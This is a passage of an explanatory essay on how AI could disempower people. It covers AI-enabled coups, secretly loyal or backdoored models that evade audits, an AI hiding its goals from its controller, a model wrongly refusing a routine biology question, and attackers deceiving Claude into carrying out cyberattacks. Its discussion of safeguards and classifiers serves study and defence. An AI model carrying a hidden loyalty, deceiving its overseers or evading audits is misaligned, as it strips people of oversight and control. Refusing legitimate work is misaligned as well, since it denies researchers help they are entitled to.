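Some people in the industry are more worried. In September, Dario Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Both have first-hand knowledge of advanced systems, but neither estimate comes from an established forecasting method. The Korea Times reports that experts do not agree on how likely any such scenario is or when it might happen.

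Amodei's scenario could easily cause the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Whether it led to the permanent disempowerment in the fifth premise would depend on how quickly people could disconnect the affected machines and whether they could still run hospitals, power grids and armies without them.

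## How a small group could take power with AI

People could also lose control if AI systems do exactly as they are told but only a few people give the orders. Until now, seizing a country has required many helpers, and that requirement has protected everyone else.

### Why coups have needed many people

In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the limits on his own power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought discussed both kinds in a 2025 AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century but had become authoritarian by 2020.

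Davidson's account of military coups follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so most of them will support whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. They may capture a radio station and announce that the generals are with them, or call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects. If nobody does, each commander can take the others' silence for consent.

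Soldiers could end up supporting a coup that most of them dislike. Suppose an officer values staying loyal to the government at 2 points, and backing the losing side would cost her 10. If she thinks the coup will succeed with probability $p$, she does better to join it when

$$-10\,(1-p) > 2 - 10p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.6.$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why a small part of an army can win. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest couldn't tell what their colleagues believed. Soldiers' beliefs about one another also protect mature democracies. Soldiers there expect their colleagues to uphold the law, so a plotter has trouble persuading anyone that he will succeed.

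New rulers also need people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government.

AI could let a small group take power without the cooperation of human soldiers or workers. Robot soldiers would follow the priorities their designers had given them, regardless of which side seemed likely to win. AI workers could keep offices and factories open during a general strike. A ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take power, and would then no longer need anyone's support.

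### Loyalty and access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three things that would make such coups more likely: AI systems that are loyal only to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, which it describes as far beyond the systems of April 2025.

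An AI system in a ministry might have to follow the law, the ministry's official purpose and the minister's instructions. These usually agree, but the system's designers must decide what it should do when they don't. Leaders have reasonable grounds for wanting their own instructions to come first, since they hold real authority. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to deploy robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but their training does not make clear which comes first, so in some situations they will carry out his illegal orders.

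If public scrutiny prevented leaders from openly demanding that AI systems be loyal to them, someone could still try to make a system loyal in secret. The ICML position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. This actor, called the principal, might be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company.

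*A research agenda for secret loyalties* explains that a model's secret loyalty can be narrow or broad in two respects. It may become active only after a particular signal, or the model may look for opportunities in every conversation. The model may take one fixed action, or choose whatever would help its principal most. Robots that changed sides on hearing a password would have a narrow loyalty, which might be enough for a coup. An AI adviser that quietly misled ministers for years would need a much broader one, and researchers don't yet know whether anyone could build that with current methods.

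In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger gave small research models narrow secret loyalties, which outside tests often missed. Kwon and colleagues also point to a commercial model, xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users discovered that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the model was drawing on its knowledge of who had made it. The case shows what favouring a principal could look like, but it is not evidence that anyone deliberately gave Grok a loyalty.

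Forethought worries most about loyalties that AI systems pass on to their successors. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then do the same to the next, until one designed systems that an army bought. However, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that training often produces behaviour nobody intended. In one experiment, models trained on examples of insecure computer code began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. A plotter could not easily rehearse a coup, so he might have to rely on a loyalty he had never fully tested.

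Exclusive access matters because a leader with much better AI than everyone else could outmanoeuvre them even if their own systems were honest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 figure that puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces, though three rivals are still far from a monopoly. Forethought expects more concentration because training costs keep rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and the first company to automate AI research may pull away from the others. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a three-month delay would leave outsiders as far behind as two and a half years would at today's pace.

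Access could also narrow inside a company. Many employees now work with the latest models because the company needs their help to develop the next ones. Once AI can do that work, the chief executive and a few colleagues could keep the unrestricted version to themselves.

As Sienicki and Sienicki caution, concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because courts, voters or rivals might still correct it.

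### Three people who might try

The table sets out the main paths in Forethought's report and what each one assumes.

| Who takes power | How | What AI must be able to do | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Openly requires military and government AI to obey him | Replace soldiers and officials | Courts and legislators fail to stop him |
| Military official | Hacks the army's robots, or the AI that advises its officers | Defeat the army's cyber defences | Few others have hacking tools as good |
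| Company leader | Supplies AI with a secret loyalty | Hide the loyalty and build it into weapons | The army depends heavily on one company's AI |
| Company leader | Builds a private army in secret | Design and manufacture weapons without human staff | The government notices too late |

A head of state would need the least sophisticated AI to take power. Davidson says the strategy is so obvious that a president would not need a brilliant AI adviser to think of it. During a crisis, the president could argue that robots should obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones already obey their operators. He might never have to order a massacre. If robots could clear any protest, he could ignore one legal limit after another, and everyone would gradually understand that nobody could stop him.

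The framers of the US Constitution meant to limit a president's control of the army, but they did not foresee military robots. Davidson thinks a president who claimed complete obedience from such robots would have a weak legal case, but he is not confident that the text forbids it.

A president could also weaken his opponents before he had any robots. AI officials could enforce rarely used laws against selected opponents, and AI strategists could help his party win elections. He could use several separate AI systems instead of a single central one. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six existing AI systems, including Lavender and the police platform in Xinjiang, and finds that separate systems can support authoritarian rule just as centralised ones can, and that their fragmentation makes them harder to oversee.

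The simplest way for a military official to take power would be through a command structure that made many robots answer to him personally. Forethought also imagines a group of officers with exclusive access to the best hacking tools. They break into an AI adviser that most of the army consults and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as a broadcast from Singh's captured radio station, but officers would hear the claim from a source they trusted. This method could work even in an army made up mostly of people.

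A company leader already has access to the AI but lacks political authority. He cannot openly demand that an army's robots obey him, so he has to act in secret, and he may still be discovered. In the AXRP interview, Davidson notes that if anyone keeps a copy of the model, investigators could find its secret loyalty years later with better tests. A general-purpose model is also unlikely to control weapons directly, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems that one person could secretly control, while military reviewers already worried about foreign spies checked for flaws.

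### Who or what could stop them?

Other people would also have powerful AI, which they could use to uncover a plot or defend against one. Davidson agrees that this would help, and he thinks two independent developers might provide much of the protection. But having powerful AI would not give rivals control of the army. If the government owns the army's robots and chooses their software, another company cannot simply install its own.

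Whistleblowers are a strong protection while companies still need staff, because if engineers knew about a planned coup, one of them would probably tell the press. Davidson urges employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out, and to insist on evidence that nobody has tampered with the company's models. This protection would weaken as AI replaced employees, which is one reason Forethought wants different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI could do all the work.

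A company also has no army, and building one has always taken years and many workers, some of whom would reveal the plan. Forethought argues that automated factories would have no workers to reveal it, and might make ordinary robots until their owner switched them to weapons. It therefore wants governments to supervise factories according to what they could produce, regardless of what they make now. This path is probably the least convincing. Davidson acknowledges that it depends much more than the others on what superintelligent AI could achieve with a small amount of physical infrastructure. The factories would also still need land, electricity and raw materials, which a government could notice or cut off.

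Armies may adopt AI slowly. A Carnegie Endowment paper, which draws on its author's experience as an Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones to examine the barriers to adoption in the US military. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the Department of Defense's budget. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that long trials and disputes between the services delayed the US military's widespread use of early laser-guided bombs, even though the bombs worked well. But she contrasts AI with such technologies, and Forethought expects competition between armies to shorten the delay, especially during a crisis. Forethought adds that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter would not need to wait for the whole army to be automated. Slow adoption does still give governments more time to decide whom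 the robots should obey.

Fear of misalignment might also deter a company leader from making an AI secretly loyal to him. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, pointed out that an AI able to hide its loyalty might also hide its own goals from the person it claimed to serve. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of the AI taking control of the world. Davidson replied that the company could keep some tests that it had not trained the AI to pass. If the company already considered the system safe enough to sell, a secret loyalty might not add much danger. He conceded that a plotter would have to deploy his AI faster than he otherwise would, and that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that.

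Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his figure for an AI takeover, but called the number "very made up." He illustrated it with two uncertain steps that each had a 40% chance. Together they give 16%, which other necessary steps would reduce. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a president or a company leader might succeed. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19%. The 10% figure is therefore better read as a sign of how seriously Davidson takes the danger than as a measurement of it. He thinks countries such as China and Russia are at greater risk because their leaders have already removed many of the limits on their power.

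### AI that obeys the law

An AI system that refused illegal orders could replace some of the protection that soldiers now provide by disobeying them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. The paper compares AI agents with human ones. The law expects a bookkeeper to refuse to falsify accounts for her employer, and holds her responsible if she does it. The threat of prison wouldn't deter an AI bookkeeper, so its developers would have to build the refusal in.

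The proposal protects people only as well as the law does. If the law allowed a president to command every robot personally, law-abiding robots would obey him. Forethought notes that giving an AI a secret loyalty may be legal, so developers would have to forbid some actions that the law allows. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that legislators wrote existing laws for people. Many offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Many AI agents together might also do harm that no single person could.

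The law is also least clear in a constitutional crisis, when it matters most. The president and the legislature may each claim that the other is acting illegally. An AI that followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules would give those people too much power. If it deferred completely to a supreme court, the judges could stage a coup themselves. Davidson suggests that the AI could predict how the judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, but somebody would still have to decide what good faith meant.

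Filan worried that this could make countries too stable, since the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agreed that it might lock in too much. A government that automated its army would be deciding in advance what the army would do if California tried to secede, even if nobody noticed.

Better laws would help law-abiding AI protect people during emergencies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends sunset clauses that automatically switch off emergency AI systems, public reports, and independent boards that can withdraw permission to use the systems. These safeguards would be hard to ignore while courts still functioned, but a leader who controlled the legislature could keep renewing the emergency.

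### Published rules

Developers can also publish their model specs, which describe how their AI systems should behave and guide the systems' training. Forethought wants these specs to prohibit help with coups, secret loyalties and attempts to get around a company's security. It tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with a domestic uprising. Publishing a spec would let outsiders object if it gave one person too much control, but it would not prove that the system followed it.

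An AI system may not recognise a coup from the small part it sees. Some steps could pass for legitimate work, such as lobbying or looking for security weaknesses to repair. A plotter could also split the work into hundreds of requests that each look harmless. Forethought therefore recommends that companies record how people use powerful systems and later compare those records with each person's official duties. These reviews would also have to cover the company's most senior managers, who could otherwise demand a version of the system without safeguards.

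Governments could accept similar limits in their contracts with developers. Forethought argues that a government can't unilaterally change a supplier's terms of service. But the dispute over Claude showed that it can exclude that supplier and buy from another. Contract terms would protect people better if every leading supplier insisted on them, or if legislators made them compulsory.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

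An audit for secret loyalties has one advantage over a general search for misaligned goals, because a loyalty must favour someone. Kwon and colleagues suggest listing likely principals and testing whether a model favours any of them over comparable people. Auditors could, for example, give the model the same business dispute many times, changing only which executive was involved, and see whether it consistently helped one of them. This would miss a principal who wasn't on the list, or a loyalty that stayed inactive until the model received a signal. A model might also recognise the test and behave impartially.

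Forethought wants auditors to check AI models for hidden loyalties by examining their internal workings, training data and training code. Companies may refuse such access to protect trade secrets, and a dominant company might understand hidden loyalties much better than its auditors. It might also be the only supplier of AI good enough to help with the audit, in which case the auditors would be relying on a system that could share the loyalty they were looking for.

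A digital fingerprint of a finished model would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty the model already had. Davidson also proposes that developers store a copy of each model securely outside the company. Auditors could compare the copy's fingerprint with that of the model in use and retest the copy as their methods improved, so a plotter could never be sure he had destroyed the evidence.

### Several suppliers and shared access

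Buying from several developers can protect an army, but only if their systems check one another. Suppose each of two companies has an independent 5% chance of supplying secretly loyal robots. If each provides half the army, the chance that at least one half is disloyal is

$$1 - 0.95^2 \approx 9.8\%,$$

which is higher than the 5% chance with a single supplier. If the other half did nothing, the disloyal half would be more than enough for a coup on Davidson's reasoning. He suggests a better arrangement, in which one company's AI controls each robot and another company's AI can shut it down. The robots could then take part in a coup only if both systems were disloyal, which has a probability of $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. That figure would be far too low if both companies had used the same AI to design their systems. A disloyal shutdown system could also disable robots that were defending the government.

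Sharing access would prevent one person from having much better advice or hacking tools than everyone else. Forethought would make AI for planning and strategy public where possible. If that were too dangerous, legislators from all the major parties, auditors and many of the developer's employees should have the same access as the president. Forethought would give powerful hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and let several parts of government oversee military research without sharing it widely. Each extra user makes a leak more likely, so sharing access to prevent coups also makes it harder to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists. Even with access to the same model, an opposition leader who could afford to run only ten copies would be at a serious disadvantage against a president with a million.

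A determined leader could try to abolish all these checks while seizing power. Forethought replies that some would be hard for one person to remove, because other powerful people would resist losing influence. It also thinks that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable checks could prevent some coups. Both replies are plausible, but they apply better to a company executive than to a popular president whose party controls the legislature.

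A single national AI project would make several of these checks harder to maintain. No independent developer would have comparable AI to audit it, and the army and civil service would depend on one supplier for their AI. But it could also reduce the pressure to race and make it easier to protect models from theft. Davidson believes a very carefully designed project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when he saw little to constrain company leaders or stop a government from demanding AI without safeguards. He would still prefer several regulated developers.

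## How biological and cyber misuse connect to disempowerment

Misuse of AI to cause harm could contribute to disempowerment if a serious attack, or the measures people take to prevent one, left them with less control over their societies. Disempowerment can also happen without any crime, and not all misuse leads to it. For example, a criminal might use AI to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Patients could die, but the hospital's managers would still be in charge once they had restored the computers, and the police could still arrest the criminal.

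### How an attack could lead to a loss of control

AI abilities that help criminals can also help people seize power. A system that finds unknown flaws in software could help a thief rob a bank, or help officers staging a coup disable the robots that guard a parliament. A system that nobody controlled could use the same ability to copy itself to other computers. Tests of AI hacking are therefore evidence about the risk of coups and AI takeovers as well as crime, although either would need much more than hacking.

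An attack can also disable the institutions people govern through. In April 2022, a criminal group's attack on Costa Rica's finance ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency in May. The country recovered and remained a democracy. Customs officers processed goods by hand while the systems were down. If AI systems had replaced those officers years earlier, nobody might have known how to do this. In Sienicki and Sienicki's notation, replacing officials with AI could lower $Q_{\text{cat}}$, the chance of avoiding a permanent loss once a catastrophe has happened.

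Disasters also give governments a reason to claim emergency powers. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France let its police search homes without a judge's approval. The state of emergency lasted almost two years, and before it ended, parliament made milder versions of several of the emergency powers permanent. Most democracies gave up their lockdown powers after the Covid-19 pandemic, but lockdowns were expensive and unpopular, so governments had good reason to end them. AI surveillance might cost little to continue, and a government could present every year without an attack as proof that it worked.

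Precautions against biological and cyber misuse can shift power even if no disaster happens. To stop criminals from getting dangerous help from AI, someone has to decide who may use the most capable systems, watch what they ask for, and cut some of them off. Whoever has that authority could also use it against an opposition party or a newspaper. How much of this control people should accept depends partly on how much AI helps attackers.

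### Can AI teach a novice to work in a laboratory?

Researchers call this help uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task compared with other available help. By early 2025, AI systems were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't show that someone with no training could use the answers in a laboratory.

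Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people in Massachusetts who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A computer randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for making a virus. The main measure was whether each person completed all three core tasks.

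| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core tasks: rate the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: rate that forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |

Neither difference in the actual results was statistically significant. Participants with AI reached more of the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

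So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes only that a large effect was unlikely.

A real attacker would face more obstacles than the participants did, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, let people do the tasks separately, and used models without the usual safety filters. But the models are now old. Most participants' work relied on systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the study.

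The age of the models matters because some failures came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' conversations and notebooks. At one stage, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of their choices as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Lack of manual skill therefore explains less of the failure than it first seemed, although nobody can know how the others would have done with the right materials.

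Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. That makes greater uplift plausible, but only another trial could show whether better advice would help novices finish the work.

AI already helps novices more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. This fits the laboratory results fairly well, since these tasks don't require hands-on skill.

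Recent models know more about biology, but not in every area. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship scored about 61% on a virology test on which experts score 21.6%. It scored roughly three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two other biology tests. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that in October the head of Britain's domestic security service warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. It also says the models AISI tested answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

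### Where Anthropic draws the line

Developers have to decide what to do before the evidence is complete. In May 2025, Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it introduced stricter safeguards for the model because it could not rule this out.

Anthropic now uses one threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold, CB-2, for help with novel types. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model can save a skilled team a lot of time without enabling it to invent a new kind of weapon. Outsiders have to rely heavily on Anthropic's judgement of its own product.

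Hong's trial also measured only one part of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to make such a weapon and one in 10,000 succeeds. There would be one success every ten years on average. If AI made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, there would be one about every seven years. If AI also led ten times as many people to try, by making the project look feasible, there would be one about every nine months. Laboratory trials can estimate how much AI raises each person's chance of success, but not how many more people would try.

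### What AI can do in a cyberattack

Cyberattacks don't require laboratory skill, and AI can carry out much of an attack itself. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed it.

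The simulated company was an easy target because it had no staff defending it and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. With so few attempts, some of that rise could be luck. But the new version also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, that no model had finished before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

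The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. The spring models then exceeded even that trend, though The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

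Spies had already used AI in real attacks before these tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers misled Claude about their purpose. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made only a handful of important decisions in each operation. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

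Claude also hindered the attackers by sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check its account. If the account is right, AI can reduce the number of skilled people a state needs for espionage. A government could also use AI to spy on its own citizens with fewer skilled people.

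In September 2026, OpenAI raised its own assessment, classifying GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model at the lower "High" level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, because a model this capable could do serious damage even if it is never released. OpenAI has to guard against both malicious users and attacks that nobody requested, like those of July.

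### Refusals, monitoring and trusted users

Developers' first safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if an attacker tried ten such prompts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is

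$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59.$$

Developers also add other safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers check requests and answers, and developers can review an account's history and close the account. An attacker who finds a prompt that the model will answer still has to get past the classifiers.

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why safeguard layers should not depend on one another. When OpenAI switched off the biology classifiers in an early version, the model refused only 2.1% of requests in one test of hazardous requests. With all the production safeguards on, the system blocked every request. SecureBio reported the weakness, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in that test even without classifiers. The model's own refusals mattered because attackers might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers.

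Safeguards also block legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a laboratory method used to analyse patient samples. Its predecessor and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all answered it. An expert gave the best open-model answer a score of 85%. The test covered only one question, but most researchers who ask about dangerous organisms are trying to treat or prevent disease, so some mistaken refusals are hard to avoid.

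Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more honest users than attackers. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million users are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would catch 99 attackers and flag about 100,000 honest users, or roughly 1,000 for each attacker caught.

Verified access reduces this problem for people who can show a good reason for asking. OpenAI is giving Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company checks who they are and lets them use Astra for work the public version would refuse. But the company decides who counts as a defender. An established security firm will probably find it easier to qualify than a volunteer who maintains free software, even if millions of people depend on her work.

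### Screening orders for DNA

A safeguard built into one AI model doesn't restrict people who use a different model. DNA screening applies later, when someone needs physical material. Companies make DNA to order for research, and screening means comparing each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is.

Most screening of synthetic DNA orders has been voluntary. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for it to be mandatory in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The US government took a partial step on 5 November with a policy that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, analyses in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from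 certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, a federal standards agency, will test the screening software. Researchers who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. Suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to every supplier, and bills to do this are pending in both chambers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules might spread because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

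Experts broadly support the policy but doubt it is enough. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of the funder Sentinel Bio, which hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

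Screening DNA orders probably takes less power from ordinary people than limits on AI do, because most people never order DNA and legitimate laboratories can still buy what they need. Screening also works no matter which AI model an attacker used. But the records show officials in detail who is doing what research, so the government still needs rules on who may see them.

### Repairing software faster

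Software repair has a similar advantage, since a criminal, a coup plotter or a rogue AI system can't use a flaw that has been repaired. AI that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

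This helps only if people install the repairs. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack in May 2017, but many organisations had not installed it, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. If defenders get a new model three months before attackers do, an organisation that takes six months to update its computers gains little from the head start. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended the usual precautions of installing updates, limiting who can get into each system and keeping good records of activity.

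### The case for restricting access

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can correct mistakes. OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused. If it had published that version's weights, other people would have kept their copies and could have trained them to stop refusing altogether. Nobody could have monitored how they used those copies.

Bostrom makes the most general argument for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear weapon from common materials. Physics happened to make this hard, but nobody knew that in advance.

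The argument depends on how many people could use such a weapon. If $N$ people could, and each has an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

Suppose each person with the means to carry out an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If a million people have the means, the chance of an attack is about 63% a year. If only 100 people do, it is about 0.01%. Persuasion and punishment can lower each person's chance of attacking, but they will never bring it to zero for everyone, so Bostrom thinks a world where many people have the means would need extremely effective policing to prevent attacks. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. For weapons that states might use, he thinks the world would also need much stronger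 global governance.

Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional, and nobody knows whether there is a technology that would by default destroy civilisation and that AI could help someone develop. He acknowledges that the surveillance he describes could make despotism worse. It would also keep citizens from organising against a government. The formula is also an incomplete guide to policy because it counts only attacks and omits what the remaining 100 people might do with their advantage over everyone else.

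### The case for spreading defence

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin worries that putting a small group in charge of powerful AI for the sake of safety could itself produce a permanent dictatorship. He instead proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better ventilation, early detection of diseases and more secure software. He calls this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". Clean indoor air, for example, protects everyone in a building without giving anyone a weapon or the power to choose who is protected.

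Supporters of open-weight models often reason in a similar way. Someone who runs a model on her own computer doesn't need a company's permission, and neither the company nor a government can easily take it away. Researchers can inspect it for hidden loyalties. The drawbacks of restriction may also outweigh its benefits, because it delays attackers only until another developer releases something comparable. That delay is mostly wasted unless people use it to strengthen their defences.

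Defending computers looks more promising than defending human bodies. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* points out that engineers can rewrite a program until it is very hard to attack, but nobody understands the human body well enough to do the same. The post concludes that vaccines and clean air would not be enough without also preventing people from creating extremely dangerous pathogens. It acknowledges that a number of biologists reject this view of the risk. Buterin's approach is also hard to apply to AI itself, since a model that is good at finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

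The difference between biology and computing suggests that access rules could differ by ability. A developer could withhold specialised help with dangerous pathogens from nearly everyone and still let people use the rest of the model for business, politics and research, where most of its power lies. Even open-weight developers might manage this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from a small model's training data. The model remained good at other subjects and resisted later attempts to teach it the removed material, although it could still use such information if someone supplied it. This approach would be much harder with hacking, because writing a good program takes mostly the same knowledge as finding flaws in one.

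For hacking tools, a temporary head start for defenders is easier to justify than permanent restriction, but somebody has to choose the defenders. Anthropic chose the partners who could use Mythos Preview, and their repairs to widely used software also protected outsiders. But a hospital or foreign government that was not on the list could not use the model to examine its own systems. As AI improves, a state in that position might have to stay on good terms with an American company to protect government systems, such as those of its tax office, from cyberattacks.

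Governments could reduce this dependence by building their own expertise. The United Kingdom recently set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to speed up medical research and try to prevent AI from being used for weapons. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind will look to provide trusted access to its models. The lab would give a public body some knowledge of what the strongest models can do, but up to two-thirds of its resources would come from companies whose safeguards it may need to criticise.

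## Policies to keep people's economic and political influence

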